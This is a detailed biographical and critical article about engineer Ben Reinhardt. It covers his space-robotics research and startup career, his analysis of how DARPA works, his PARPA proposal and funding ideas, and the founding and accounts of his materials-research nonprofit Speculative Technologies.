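# Ben Reinhardt: from space robotics and startups to Speculative Technologies

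## Education, NASA and the startup years

Ben Reinhardt is an American engineer who founded and runs Speculative Technologies, a nonprofit research organization for materials and manufacturing. Each of its research programs lasts several years and has one leader with wide authority to coordinate several projects toward a single technology. This model comes from DARPA, the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency, which began in 1958 as ARPA and funds high-risk technology research.

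Before that, Reinhardt spent roughly a decade moving between a university, NASA and technology startups. A startup is a new company that aims to grow very fast, usually on investors' money rather than its own earnings. Venture capital firms supply that money. They raise funds from outside investors, buy shares in many startups and count on a few large successes to pay for the rest. An entrepreneur-in-residence is someone such a firm or a similar organization hosts for a while, either to work out their next company or to help other founders with theirs.

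The fullest account of these years is the career essay in *Works in Progress* magazine in which Reinhardt announced Speculative Technologies. The essay argues that each job was a failed search for the right institution, and it is Reinhardt's own account of why each one ended. Papers and patents provide a separate check on the work at Cornell and Magic Leap. For the rest of this period, the other sources are mostly one-paragraph biographies, probably close to Reinhardt's own wording.

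### Caltech

Reinhardt studied mechanical engineering and history at the California Institute of Technology (Caltech). *Ben Reinhardt*, a biography from the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), lists one Bachelor of Science in both subjects. His history studies included work on the shift from amphorae, the clay jars of ancient Mediterranean trade, to wooden barrels, according to the Foresight Institute's *Ben Reinhardt*.

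The essay opens with Reinhardt's memory of a sign on a building. The sign quoted the engineer Theodore von Kármán as saying that scientists study the world as it is and engineers "create the world that has never been." Reinhardt judges every later employer by that saying. Lifeboat Foundation's *Ben Reinhardt Is On A Mission To Make Sci-Fi A Reality*, which reposts part of a launch profile, words the saying slightly differently and describes it as part of a mural on the back of a Caltech building.

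By Reinhardt's account, recent graduates around 2010 had few obvious places to build new kinds of machines. Most startups made software, and jobs in industry seemed to involve making boxes to someone else's specifications. University labs were putting out press releases about morphing aircraft and self-driving cars, so he applied to graduate school.

### The Cornell "tractor beam"

Reinhardt did his doctorate in space robotics at Cornell, in the laboratory of Mason Peck, an aerospace engineer who spent two years as NASA's chief technologist. A profile of Peck in the student newspaper mentioned an unnamed student's work on a real-life tractor beam (Banerjee, 2014). The name comes from science fiction, where a tractor beam seizes a distant ship without touching it. Cornell's version used ordinary electromagnetism and worked at a range of centimeters.

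The force depends on eddy currents, which are loops of current that a changing magnetic field drives inside nearby metal. These currents produce their own magnetic field, which opposes the change, and the two fields push on each other. The metal must be conductive but need not be magnetic, so the force can act on the outer structure of most satellites, which is largely aluminum and which an ordinary magnet will not grip. *A New Actuator for On-Orbit Inspection*, a conference poster on the device, argues that existing ways for one spacecraft to push another need either physical contact or propellant. Contact risks damage and propellant runs out, whereas an eddy-current device needs only electricity.

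The idea predates Reinhardt's work on it. Shoer (2011), in *How to Build a Tractor Beam*, showed the effect on a tabletop by moving a large magnet near metal. Shoer (2013), in *Spacecraft Research is at it again*, described Reinhardt's controlled experiment, in which a pendulum twitched as bare aluminum was attracted and repelled without contact. Reinhardt was also mapping how the force varied with the design. Shoer had left the lab by then, which makes this the best outside description of the early work, though a friendly one. The uses then under discussion were ambitious, such as catching dead satellites and perhaps even asteroids.

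By the end of his doctorate, Reinhardt's goal was smaller and better defined. In *A new actuator for on-orbit inspection*, Reinhardt and Peck (2015) presented an "induction coupler", a set of permanent magnets that a motor spins close to a metal surface. The spinning magnets drag sideways on the surface or push away from it, and several sets together can steer a small robot. They intended it for a small spacecraft that would move over the outside of a structure like the International Space Station and inspect it without touching it.

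The physics helps explain the modest goal. The force falls off with roughly the fourth power of distance, so doubling the gap leaves about a sixteenth of the push. Spinning the magnets faster increases the force almost proportionally at first, but the gains shrink at high frequencies because the currents crowd into a thinner layer of the metal. Small off-the-shelf motors and magnets produced sideways forces measured in millinewtons, and one millinewton is about the weight of a tenth of a gram. Friction would overwhelm that force on Earth, but in orbit a steady millinewton would move a four-kilogram inspector (the mass limit in the design study) about 45 centimeters in the first minute.

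Reinhardt and Peck used a mathematical model of the forces to simulate maneuvers that would move the robot along three directions and turn it around three axes, the six ways a free body can move. They also ran experiments on a low-friction test bed. The Spacecraft Research lab's page, *Eddy-Current Actuation Research*, has video of the prototype moving itself across an air table, where a cushion of air removes most of the friction. An air table lets a machine slide and turn in only one plane, which covers three of the six motions at a time, so the claim of control over all six together rests on the simulation.

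Spacecraft Research's *Eddy-Current Actuation Publications* lists Reinhardt's conference papers from 2011 on, starting with an "Eddy-Current Space Tug", and a 2016 article with Peck in the *Journal of Spacecraft and Rockets*. Others in the lab then built on this work. Wilson and Peck (2019), in *Experimental Demonstration of Eddy-Current Technology for Relative Positioning*, cited that article and put aluminum targets of 368 and 406 grams on an air track tilted by 0.35 degrees. Their magnet arrays weighed 88 and 157 grams, and the motors drew about six watts each. They could control the targets' position against gravity, which takes 22 to 24 millinewtons on that slope, but only from roughly a centimeter away, so the name "tractor beam" is generous. The lab was still publishing on the technique in 2023, according to Spacecraft Research's *Publications and Conference Proceedings*.

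Reinhardt decided early not to stay in academia. Reinhardt complains in the essay that universities reward novelty, but a new idea does not by itself become a machine that anyone uses. As an example, Reinhardt cites NASA's studies of advanced concepts, which contain many physically plausible designs, such as telescopes on the far side of the Moon, that nobody has built.

### Summers at NASA

The fellowship that paid for Reinhardt's doctorate also sent him to NASA in the summers. He worked in a garage beside a six-legged lunar rover the size of a tank, and helped build a rig that physically simulated microgravity in three dimensions. These details come only from the essay. Short biographies disagree about where he built tractor beams. The Foresight Institute's places the work at NASA, while Science Better's *Learning from DARPA*, from January 2021, places it at Cornell. The papers and Shoer's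 account support Cornell.

NASA, unlike a university, could put a new technology into use. But Reinhardt thought it had other defects. It must justify its work in advance to Congress and taxpayers, which is often hard to do for important technology. Politics also shapes what it builds. Reinhardt's example is the Space Launch System, NASA's giant rocket, for which legislation dictates where contractors must make certain components. NASA also usually builds a single expensive machine, and Reinhardt wanted technologies that spread the way cars and electric lights did.

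### Magic Leap

Reinhardt finished the doctorate in 2015 and joined Magic Leap, a startup developing augmented-reality headsets, which overlay computer images on the wearer's view of the real world. In the essay, Reinhardt admits to claiming proficiency in the programming language C++ to get the job, despite having written only graduate-student MATLAB, and to spending the month before it started cramming. The Foresight Institute describes the job as computer vision, while AI Council's *Ben Reinhardt* describes it as "product and deep learning".

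The patents are better evidence of what the work involved, and they cover two inventions. *Localization determination for mixed reality systems* (Kho and Reinhardt, 2018) concerns shared experiences. For two people to see the same virtual object in the same spot, both headsets must determine their position and orientation relative to common reference points. Satellite positioning accurate enough for this is expensive, so the application offered another method. The earliest filing dates from January 2017, according to the European Patent Office's *Localization Determination for Mixed Reality Systems* (2021). Patent Leaderboard, an index of inventors, lists a first US patent in October 2020 and two more by July 2023 on its page *Benjamin Zaaron Reinhardt*.

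The other invention fits digital content to a room. The software identifies elements in the content and surfaces around the wearer, then matches them, so a video might go on a bare wall. Magic Leap's *Matching Content To A Spatial 3d Environment* (2018) traces back to a May 2017 filing. Reinhardt's share is harder to judge here because *Matching content to a spatial 3D environment* (Balasubramanyam, Bastov and colleagues, 2022) lists 14 inventors. Both filing dates fit Reinhardt's recollection of having spent "a couple of years" at the company, but they don't show that either method was used in a headset sold to the public.

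Google had led a $542 million investment in Magic Leap that became public in October 2014, according to Bye's *Magic Leap's Origin Story & Goal of "Neurologically-True Reality"*. In Reinhardt's view, having that much money was part of the trouble. He explains why most fully in a December 2020 podcast interview, Jarvis's *Innovation Systems with Ben Reinhardt*. Magic Leap was trying to build an entirely new way of using a computer, which meant developing many pieces at once, and that work did not fit the schedule on which it had to release a product and start showing growth.

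Reinhardt then drew a more general lesson about systems that become valuable only when several new components work together. His patent is a fair example, since a way to place two people in the same virtual scene is of little use until both own a headset they want to wear. Investors expect a company's value to keep rising before the system is complete, so companies tend to try to make money from each component. That takes effort away from the whole system, which is repeatedly delayed and never finished.

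The essay gives a somewhat different account, in which the pressure led to short-term design decisions that left the headset much like its competitors and "arguably" ended its chance of a large effect. In neither the essay nor the interview does Reinhardt name a component that Magic Leap tried to sell separately, so the lesson about components is better read as a generalization from his experience than as a history of the company. It is also one employee's view. Reinhardt grants that the technology still needed research, and nobody can know whether more patient investors would have improved the headset or only delayed it.

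### Eldercare robots, venture capital and Singapore

Reinhardt next thought that a founder could avoid the trap by setting investors' expectations from the start. The resulting company was meant to help older adults stay in their own homes. One remote operator would use several modified telepresence robots, essentially video screens on wheels, to check on people with dementia who did not need physical help. The robots would gradually take on physical tasks as the technology improved. This order was sensible because it put off the hardest robotics until there was a business to pay for it.

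The eldercare robotics company still faced the pressures of a large investment. As Reinhardt describes it, such an investment raises expectations and shortens the schedule, which leads to either worse technology or missed targets. The structure of the eldercare industry would also have let the company keep little of the value it created, so it was a bad business until the robots were far more mature. Reinhardt adds that he is terrible at sales. This matters when weighing his account, because a company with a poor market and a weak salesman may fail under any kind of investor.

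Very little outside evidence exists for this period. The biographies agree that Reinhardt worked on robots, but they name no company and differ on how many there were. AI Council mentions a single robotics company, the Federation of American Scientists describes Reinhardt as "attempting to create startups", and in the interview with Jarvis, Reinhardt seems to say there were a couple.

Reinhardt then tried working on the investing side, as an entrepreneur-in-residence at the venture capital firm Susa Ventures. The essay places this after the company failed, but the Science Better biography mentions the Susa post and the eldercare robots in the same sentence, so the two may have overlapped. No source gives dates for either. If Reinhardt started at Magic Leap in 2015 and stayed a couple of years, both fall between about 2017 and 2019.

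Reinhardt had hoped to back difficult technology and let it develop at its own pace, but he found that venture capitalists cannot be patient because they answer to their own investors. He explained to Jarvis that they must raise a new fund every couple of years, which requires showing that their existing holdings are gaining value. A startup's shares get a new price only when it raises another round of money. Even a ten-year investment therefore has to produce a steady series of higher prices, and research seldom progresses so evenly.

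In 2019 Reinhardt moved from San Francisco to Singapore to be an entrepreneur-in-residence at Entrepreneur First, according to AI Council. Here the title meant helping other people form teams and build companies from scratch around difficult technology. The career essay omits this post, and the only recorded reason for leaving is Reinhardt's remark to Jarvis that helping others start companies "wasn't quite right either". By the time of that conversation, in December 2020, Reinhardt had stopped looking for a better job at existing institutions and was studying how they worked, especially DARPA.

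## Studying DARPA and designing a private version of it

Reinhardt did much of his research on institutions by talking to the people who ran or studied them. Several guests on his podcast, *Idea Machines*, came from organizations that try to turn research into technology in unusual ways. In the episode *DARPA and Advanced Manufacturing with William Bonvillian*, he interviewed an MIT lecturer and former Senate adviser who had been writing about DARPA for more than a decade. Reinhardt told listeners he had wanted for years to compare notes with Bonvillian.

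Reinhardt spent the rest of the work reading and writing, at first independently. ChinaTalk, a policy podcast, introduced him as "an independent researcher and robotics PhD". By October 2021 the Astera Institute, a nonprofit that funds science and technology, listed him as a fellow.

### How a DARPA program works

Reinhardt's 2020 essay *Why Does Darpa Work?* treats the agency as an outlier and examines which of its habits others could copy. He credits DARPA with driving the creation of technologies including weather satellites, GPS, personal computers and the internet. His explanation centers on its roughly 100 program managers, each of whom designs research programs, chooses the groups that will carry them out and coordinates their work. DARPA has no laboratories, so its research is externalized, meaning that universities, companies and other outside groups do it under contract.

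A program manager starts by reading, questioning specialists and holding small workshops to find out what is blocking a technology. The manager then pays for "seedlings", small projects that test the riskiest part of the idea. A set of seedlings costs $1 million to $5 million in total. If the results look good, the manager seeks approval for a full program, and this is the only official checkpoint before launch. Once the program is running, the manager can quickly move money from a group that is stuck to one that is making progress.

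These two features put the program manager in charge. In a passage quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Why and how does DARPA work?* (2020), Reinhardt writes that the single checkpoint takes control away from DARPA's directors, while the movable money takes it away from the research groups. With an ordinary grant, by contrast, a committee approves a plan in advance, and the researcher has to follow it even if the first six months show it was wrong.

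Reinhardt estimates that only 5 to 10 of every 100 programs produce transformative research, yet DARPA ends only about 10% of projects early. These figures are consistent because a program is a high-risk bundle of lower-risk projects. For example, if a program needed ten independent projects to succeed and each had an 80% chance, the chance of all ten succeeding would be about 11%. Each research group takes on a reasonable project with a good chance of success, while the program manager carries the risk that the combined results won't achieve the program's goal. Reinhardt thinks this lets DARPA take on problems involving a whole system, which a company or the recipient of a single grant would avoid.

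Managers stay for four or five years at most, according to Marginal Revolution, and the turnover brings in new ideas. DARPA also stays small on purpose and pays its staff less than they could earn elsewhere. Still, Defense Department budget documents that Reinhardt cites put its 2020 budget at $3.6 billion, or roughly $36 million for each program manager.

The economist Tyler Cowen, who co-writes Marginal Revolution, called the essay "one of the best pieces of this year". This was valuable attention for an independent researcher, but Cowen was a sympathetic reader. He had found the essay through Patrick Collison, a founder of the payments company Stripe, and the two had already called for a new field to study how progress happens.

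The essay's main weakness is that it reasons from a success. DARPA's habits may have caused its results, or they may be harmless features of an agency with a lot of money, great prestige and a military customer. Looking at organizations that had the same habits and failed would help show which. Reinhardt discusses imitators and thinks most start too big or with too much process. That is plausible, but it makes the theory harder to refute, since almost any failed imitator can be said to have copied DARPA badly.

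### Work that existing institutions leave out

DARPA only pays for work with some connection to defense, so Reinhardt next asked who else could use its methods, and on what. In January 2021, Science Better quoted his hypothesis that some projects involve too much research for a startup and too much engineering for a university. He attributes this gap to institutional constraints, which are features of an institution that stop it from doing certain kinds of work well, however able or well-meaning its people are.

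Venture capital is his clearest case. The fundraising cycle he had described to Jarvis steers funds away from work whose value does not visibly rise every few years, even if that work would eventually pay off well. Reinhardt's favorite example of such work is the personal computer. In 1962, J. C. R. Licklider began the ARPA program behind much of modern computing, and the first big financial payoff was arguably Apple's stock market listing in 1980. Venture funds generally want returns in five to seven years.

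Universities are constrained by their demand for novelty, which had helped put Reinhardt off an academic career. An engineer who wants a machine to work should use as few new ideas as possible, but a professor gets little credit for combining old ones. A project must also fit within a doctoral student's four to seven years, and coordinating several labs earns almost no credit. Reinhardt imagines a chemistry group that could build a new molecular process if a good simulation first narrowed down the options. The chemists cannot write the simulation, and the people who could write it don't know enough chemistry to make it useful. Although nobody opposes the collaboration, arranging it is not part of anyone's job.

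Reinhardt argues that a constraint can make some kinds of work rare without making them impossible, so a few successes, such as SpaceX, do not show that nothing is missing. A more serious objection is that the gap exists for good reason, because the easy discoveries have been made. Reinhardt admits that he can't rule this out. He argues only that corporate research declined for other reasons, such as foreign competition and pressure from shareholders, and would have declined even if plenty of good ideas remained.

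### Why copy DARPA and not Bell Labs

Reinhardt responded in 2021 with *Shifting the Impossible to the Inevitable*, a book-length web document subtitled "A Private ARPA User Manual". It proposes an organization called PARPA ("Private ARPA") to do the work that universities and startups leave out.

Bell Labs, the research arm of the telephone company AT&T and the birthplace of the transistor, was a more obvious model than DARPA. Great industrial laboratories once did the work that Reinhardt found missing. They let people try a general-purpose technology on many uses before choosing one, let projects grow slowly, and had manufacturing experts on hand while a prototype was still easy to change.

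Reinhardt concludes that such laboratories needed three conditions at once: the parent company had monopoly-like profits, the technology had obvious potential, and the technology protected the company from a threat to its survival. He shows why the last condition matters with the example of Xerox, whose research center in Palo Alto developed both the laser printer and much of the personal computer. Xerox already sold copiers, so it knew how to make and sell the printer, but it had no comparable use for the computer, which reached the public mainly through Apple and Microsoft. In 2021, Reinhardt thought corporate AI laboratories met all three conditions, but he saw few companies with physical technologies that did, and he thought no policy could create one.

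DARPA still works and does not need a monopoly or its own laboratories. Reinhardt argues that a private version could also do some things better. A government agency must advertise openly, treat applicants evenly and account for its spending. These reasonable demands tend to rule out the unusual bets that produce exceptional results. Former program managers say DARPA also turns down ideas with too little military use.

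Reinhardt's argument doesn't fully account for his own rule that expensive research keeps its funding only if it eventually helps its patron deal with an existential threat. He suspects that DARPA can survive a 5–10% success rate because the US government cares so much about military superiority. A private ARPA has no patron with that kind of need. Copying DARPA therefore avoids the monopoly problem but leaves the money problem largely unsolved, which is presumably why so much of the manual is about funding.

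### The plan, in order

PARPA was to grow in stages, with each stage earning the trust needed for the next:

1. One or two people design research programs by reading, interviewing experts and running workshops. They move on once they have about five programs worth pursuing.
2. Several program managers run seedling experiments and launch programs as semi-independent organizations. This needs about $10 million a year.
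3. PARPA runs about seven full programs itself and helps the successful ones become companies, nonprofits or part of an existing firm. This needs at least $60 million a year.
4. Any surplus goes into an endowment, until PARPA can live on the income.

Reinhardt chose to start small because a large initial fund raises expectations and makes mistakes harder to correct. But the low success rate of individual programs means PARPA would need to run several. He arrived at seven by assuming that each has a 10% chance of success, the top of his 5–10% range, which gives about a 52% chance of at least one success. At 5%, seven programs have only a 30% chance of producing a success, and PARPA would need 14 for a better than even chance. At his assumed $8 million per program, 14 programs would cost about $112 million a year before any seedlings, nearly twice his minimum. The $8 million is also optimistic,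 since he found that DARPA's programs averaged $12 million between 2018 and 2020.

The manual's plan relies on externalized research, especially early in a program. An outside lab may have the only person who can make a certain molecule, or a machine that would be absurd to buy for one experiment. Outside work is also easy to stop. Reinhardt expected these advantages to shrink as a program matured, because its parts come to depend on each other more, and people under one roof can sort out the resulting problems faster. In 2021 he therefore proposed the "exploratory program organization", a temporary body that begins as a set of outside contracts and gradually hires the people doing the work. He later moved further away from purely external research.

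This also separates PARPA from the focused research organization (FRO), a temporary nonprofit in which one team builds a specific scientific tool, dataset or technology as a public good. Adam Marblestone, a biophysicist who promotes FROs, presented the two ideas alongside Reinhardt in a Foresight Institute session, *FRO & PARPA*. An FRO suits a project whose builders already know what to build. PARPA was meant to start earlier, when several approaches were still competing and nobody knew which groups would be needed.

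Reinhardt sketched two programs in detail. One was general-purpose telerobotics, meaning robots that a person could control from a distance to do many kinds of physical work. It returns to the problem behind his failed startup. He names elder care as an especially good test because it requires both strength and delicacy. A robot's touch sensors, arms and internet delay affect one another, so improving only one may achieve little. The other program was positional chemistry, which would build materials by placing molecules where a designer wants them. Some chemists think this is impossible, and an initial program in this area would mainly try to find out whether they are right.

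### Paying for research that may never make money

Reinhardt doubted that PARPA could ever support itself from its inventions. To test this, he made a "sketchy" estimate, as he called it, of whether DARPA could have done so. He put its total cost since 1958 at $221 billion in 2021 dollars. Large public companies that owe their existence to DARPA technology were worth about $11.2 trillion, but he assumed that DARPA would have owned only a tiny part of them, worth $22.5 billion. By this estimate, DARPA would have recovered about a tenth of its costs.

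The result depends almost entirely on the assumed stake, which works out to 0.2%. A stake of 2% would have covered the whole cost, ignoring how long the money took to arrive. Reinhardt's better argument is that the technologies might never have become so valuable if DARPA had tried to charge for them. Patents make an invention more expensive to combine with others, and the most important inventions tend to be the ones people combine with many things. He acknowledges that he can't prove this, because nobody can rerun history with a different patent policy.

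His solution combined a nonprofit with a for-profit company. The nonprofit would control the research, own the results, and accept donations. It would also own part of the company, which outside investors could buy into. When a program produced something suitable for a business, the nonprofit would license it to the company at a fair price, and the company would set up a new firm and keep perhaps 10% of it. Gifts and any surplus would go into an endowment to fund further research.

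The program managers would work for the company, on contract to the nonprofit, and would own shares in the whole company. Reinhardt did not want a manager whose program became a startup to get rich while one whose program produced a freely available process got nothing, because managers would then soon stop proposing free processes. He warned that lawyers would probably reject parts of the scheme, and presented it as an ideal from which to start negotiating.

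The endowment was the least realistic part. To spend $1 billion a year at a 4% return, PARPA would need $25 billion, and very few universities have that much. Reinhardt called the goal "possibly unreachable". Until it had the endowment, PARPA would depend on donors, who often want visible progress once or twice a year, a constraint much like the one he had found in venture capital.

### Public money for independent organizations

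Reinhardt suggested a different source of money in *Fund Organizations, Not Projects*, a policy paper published in January 2022 by the Institute for Progress, a think tank. The Federation of American Scientists' version names him as its author. The paper proposes that the National Science Foundation (NSF), which mostly pays for specific projects with agreed milestones, fund whole research organizations and let them decide how to use the money.

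The first part would cost $100 million a year for ten years and support 5 to 15 organizations. Each would have to raise private donations first. NSF would then add one to ten times as much, with a higher multiple for organizations that had more donors, so that one rich supporter could not steer the program. Researchers could also petition for an organization that donors had overlooked. The second part would set aside another $100 million a year to support up to two outstanding organizations indefinitely, at $50 million each. Reinhardt borrowed this idea from Kanjun Qiu and Michael Nielsen, who compare it to the way governments took over libraries that philanthropists had started. The arrangement would give donors some assurance that their work would continue after they lost interest in it.

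An independent board would grade every organization each year. One F, or a D three years in a row, would end the funding. An A+ or two A grades within five years would qualify an organization for permanent support, and an A+ would require work worthy of a Nobel Prize.

The yearly grades fit badly with Reinhardt's other writing. The manual allows three to five years for even the first programs to show tangible results, and says major technologies can take 20 years. A board that was strict about early progress could expel a good organization just before its first result. Reinhardt tries to prevent this by asking for experienced reviewers and a broad judgment with no fixed metrics, so much would depend on who sat on the board.

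His evidence that private management works better is also thin. He relies mostly on four comparisons, including SpaceX's Starship against NASA's Space Launch System and private fusion companies against ITER, the international fusion project. He chose the pairs himself, and they have no common measure of success. ITER and the fusion startups began decades apart. The comparisons do show that some private teams can move much faster. That is enough to justify an experiment, but not to predict how 15 varied organizations would do.

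Reinhardt also had a stake in the outcome. According to the manual, government grants tended to be either below $1 million or above $100 million, and neither size suited PARPA. The proposed money, split among 5 to 15 organizations, would give each about $7 million to $20 million a year, close to what PARPA's second stage required. The paper also lists private ARPAs among the new kinds of organization that could benefit.

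### An explanation as a prediction

PARPA soon came up in discussions of how to reform science. The Foresight Institute described Reinhardt as setting it up for work that was also "too weird for the government". A reply in *“Progress” alternative to GiveWell?*, a Progress Forum thread about where to donate, listed it with the Arc Institute and other new research organizations. Stewart Brand, who founded the *Whole Earth Catalog*, recommended the manual in October 2022 as "a good, long piece on how DARPA works", according to the link-sharing site upcarta. These readers found the ideas interesting but had not tested them.

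Adam Russell (2023), a former DARPA program manager, observed that the number of ARPA-like agencies was growing faster than knowledge of how to run one, and asked how any of them could know whether the assumptions behind its methods were valid. He proposed "intelligible failure", which means using failures to test predictions and learn which assumptions were wrong. Reinhardt's account of DARPA also implies a prediction, that an organization outside DARPA will produce unusual results if it gives temporary managers real authority and the freedom to move money.

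The manual had already partly met this demand by presenting PARPA's design as a series of hypotheses. The early ones are modest: that skilled researchers with unfashionable ideas exist and can be found, that they will agree to work with a new organization, and that someone can design good programs repeatedly, not just once by luck. Reinhardt also lists ways the whole approach could be wrong. Institutional structure may matter much less than the people involved. A private ARPA may need government money, or it may drift back toward papers and profits because it has to work with universities and companies. Coordinated programs could even be a relic of the Cold War, in which case the best policy would be to fund good people and leave them alone.

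He kept these separate from reasons why PARPA in particular might fail, so that one bad attempt would not discredit the model. This is fair, but it weakens the test, and the low success rate weakens it much more. If every program has a 10% chance of success, there is a 48% chance that all seven will fail, so PARPA could spend $60 million a year for five years, produce nothing, and leave the theory almost as plausible as before. The hypotheses about finding people and designing programs could be tested much sooner and for less money, and Reinhardt began with those when he turned PARPA into Speculative Technologies.

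## Founding Speculative Technologies: money, board and working method

Speculative Technologies was originally named PARPA, Inc. According to Siviq, a website that republishes nonprofit filings, the organization's first tax return, for 2022, records the name change and lists 2022 as the year of formation and Delaware as the legal home. The 2023 return on Siviq lists $1,121 in contributions for 2021, so some fundraising came slightly earlier.

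Speculative Technologies launched publicly in February 2023. On February 20, The Roots of Progress, a blog about technological progress, recommended Reinhardt's launch essay and mentioned coverage in Forbes. In the essay, Reinhardt claimed that work like William Shockley's on the transistor would probably not survive in today's institutions. On February 21, he took questions from readers of the Progress Forum in *AMA* (Reinhardt, 2023).

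The launch profile, which the Lifeboat Foundation partly reposts, names Schmidt Futures, Patrick Collison, Protocol Labs and the Sloan Foundation as the initial backers. Schmidt Futures is a philanthropic organization founded by Eric Schmidt, the former Google chief executive, and Wendy Schmidt. Collison, the Stripe founder, had already helped spread Reinhardt's DARPA essay. Protocol Labs develops software for decentralized computer networks, and the Sloan Foundation was founded by Alfred P. Sloan, who ran General Motors. The 2022 tax return on Siviq confirms Schmidt Futures and Protocol Labs as donors and adds the Survival and Flourishing Foundation. It lists about $700,000 in grants, out of $1.18 million in total contributions. The public copy withholds the amount each donor gave.

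The profile also names two board members. Kanjun Qiu founded the AI research company Generally Intelligent and had co-written the proposal for permanent government support that Reinhardt borrowed in his policy paper. Adam Marblestone ran Convergent Research and brought experience with focused research organizations, the kind most similar to what Reinhardt was building. The tax returns also list both as unpaid directors who give about two hours a week. Reinhardt holds the third vote, so Qiu and Marblestone could overrule him together. But both already believed in new kinds of research organization, so they are more likely to question how Reinhardt carries out the idea than the idea itself.

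### Why the hybrid became a nonprofit

Reinhardt's 2021 plan paired a nonprofit with a company that investors could buy into. Only the nonprofit appeared, and its tax returns for 2022 and 2023 list no related organization. Reinhardt explained why in a December 2024 podcast interview with OSV (O'Shaughnessy Ventures), whose advisory council he had joined. He said he has nothing against markets but could not tell investors "with a straight face" that he would beat the stock market.

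Reinhardt had run Monte Carlo simulations of the organization's finances, simulating them many times with random outcomes. He thought it had about a one in 1,000 chance of drastically outperforming the market over 30 years. That is a poor offer, because if the other 999 outcomes returned nothing, the successful one would have to return 1,000 times as much as the market just to match it on average.

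In the launch announcement, Reinhardt makes a broader argument based on spillovers, the benefits of an invention that go to people other than the inventor. He cites a study that found firms capture only 2% of the social benefits of their innovations. He adds that DARPA would have lost money over its lifetime even if it had owned 1% of every company that depends on the internet.

The 2% figure is weaker evidence than it seems, because it describes innovation by firms that investors were often happy to fund. Investors care whether the captured part of the benefit exceeds the cost, and how soon, and 2% of an enormous benefit can be an excellent return. Reinhardt's case is therefore stronger for research whose uses are decades away or hard to foresee than for valuable technology in general.

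The manual had already argued that charging for inventions can hold them back. In a June 2024 interview on Lux Capital's podcast *The Orthogonal Bet*, Reinhardt added that an organization that must make money kills projects when nobody can imagine the business model. He imagined a Bell Labs that kept the transistor to itself, which might have produced very fancy undersea relay systems and no computer industry. The example is good, but AT&T licensed the transistor while the US government was suing it under antitrust law, so generosity was not its only motive.

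Reinhardt acknowledges that becoming a nonprofit had a drawback. Sales are one of the most powerful ways to find out whether anyone wants what you are making, and a nonprofit research lab has to do without them for years. Instead, he keeps asking whether the work is useful, but the answer depends on the judgment of people already committed to it.

### The focus on materials and manufacturing

PARPA could have worked on almost anything, and its two sample programs were in robotics and chemistry. Speculative Technologies narrowed the focus to materials and the processes that turn them into useful things. Reinhardt's favorite example is stainless steel, which he dates to 1915. Without it, he told OSV, there would be no syringes for delivering vaccines and no steel vats for producing most medicines. Its makers wanted better knives and forks, and they could not have planned for vats of genetically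 modified bacteria decades before anyone knew that genes were made of DNA.

The example illustrates two claims. New materials are "the thing behind the thing", so people who care about medicine or climate tend to overlook them. The materials are also hard to justify to a funder in advance, because their biggest effects are often unintended. Speculative Technologies' *Materials and Manufacturing Underpin Civilization*, the essay version of a conference talk, argues in deliberately provocative terms that the materials in the reader's device, and the processes behind them, matter more to progress than the smallpox vaccine.

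Reinhardt had explained his reasoning more fully to forum readers. He argued that much progress comes from the second-order effects of technologies, and that materials and manufacturing produce these effects most often. He also thought that work on them tends to fall into the gap he had described between universities and startups. He doubted that materials would ever excite venture capitalists as much as software, which has higher profit margins and much shorter development times.

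Stainless steel came out of steel companies' own laboratories, so it shows that new materials matter but not that existing institutions fail to produce them. It is also a success chosen in hindsight. A fair test would count the new alloys and fibers that failed, and compare what the next million dollars would achieve in materials with what it would achieve in, say, vaccines. Reinhardt does not attempt this, and told forum readers that he is "not a fan" of ranking all causes on one scale.

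### The four phases of a program

Speculative Technologies' home page, *Humanity Needs New Frontiers*, describes five-year research efforts that each have four phases and a program lead, the organization's term for a program manager. Reinhardt explained the phases to OSV.

A program starts with roadmapping. The lead works out what the technology would need in order to succeed and looks for possibilities that would make it worthless if true. Quick experiments then test the most dangerous of these, as DARPA's seedlings do, and stopping at this point is a good result. A startup finds it much harder to stop, because its investors would rather it find another use for their money. Reinhardt grants that this sometimes works, as when a failed video game became the messaging service Slack, but he thinks it more often traps a general-purpose technology in a tiny niche.

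Reinhardt's example of investors handling this well is biotech. They release money in installments as a drug passes agreed tests, and everyone knows a drug that gets through its trials will have a large market. In other fields, people argue about whether the data are good enough, and investors change their minds about what evidence they want.

The quick experiments can only partly test the ideas Reinhardt most wants to pursue. He distinguishes "lean" ideas, which are cheap to check and which markets handle well, from "fat" ideas, which take a lot of time and money even to judge. A quick experiment can reveal a fatal flaw in a fat idea, but it can't show that the idea works. A program can therefore pass its second phase and still be very uncertain to succeed when the expensive part begins.

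In the building phase, the lead may coordinate university labs and startups, hire a team in-house, or do something in between. This is more flexible than the 2021 plan, which relied on outside groups at first and brought the work together later.

The last phase gets the technology into use, and planning for it has to start during roadmapping. A fiber that performs well in the lab is useless if it doesn't meet the tolerances of the machine that will use it. Reinhardt admires a DARPA program manager who asked a company (Reinhardt believes it made biomedical devices) to promise to adopt a technology if it ever worked. The company agreed because it didn't expect to have to. Other programs might end in a license, a public dataset, a startup or a new nonprofit.

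Reinhardt also describes a scientific instrument with a market of $10 million a year. A company that won the whole market and spent $250,000 a year on each employee, including overheads, could employ 36 people and still make $1 million in annual profit. That would be a healthy small business. But if it sold for three times its yearly sales, a venture fund with a fifth of the shares would receive only $6 million, which would make little difference to a $200 million fund that hopes to multiply its money.

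The company also couldn't have paid for its own research. Reinhardt once assumed that a program would cost $8 million a year, so five years would cost $40 million, or 40 years of those profits. The business works only if someone else has paid for the development and doesn't want the money back. A donor would have to believe that the instrument was worth far more to science than scientists would pay for it. That may well be true of some instruments, but nobody can tell which ones from sales figures.

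### Three years of accounts

The organization's tax returns indicate how far it has got with this method. The figures below, in thousands of dollars, come from its 2022, 2023 and 2024 returns on Siviq.

| | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Contributions | 1,175 | 629 | 902 |
| Income from services | 0 | 86 | 194 |
| Total revenue | 1,175 | 715 | 1,096 |
| Spending | 388 | 778 | 839 |
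| Grants to outside organizations | 135 | 40 | 0 |
| Net assets at year end | 787 | 723 | 981 |

The organization lived within its means and had more than a year's spending in reserve at the end of 2024, but it was far smaller than planned. It spent about a twelfth in 2024 of the $10 million a year that PARPA's second stage was supposed to need. Over all three years it spent $2 million, a quarter of what Reinhardt had assumed for one year of one full program.

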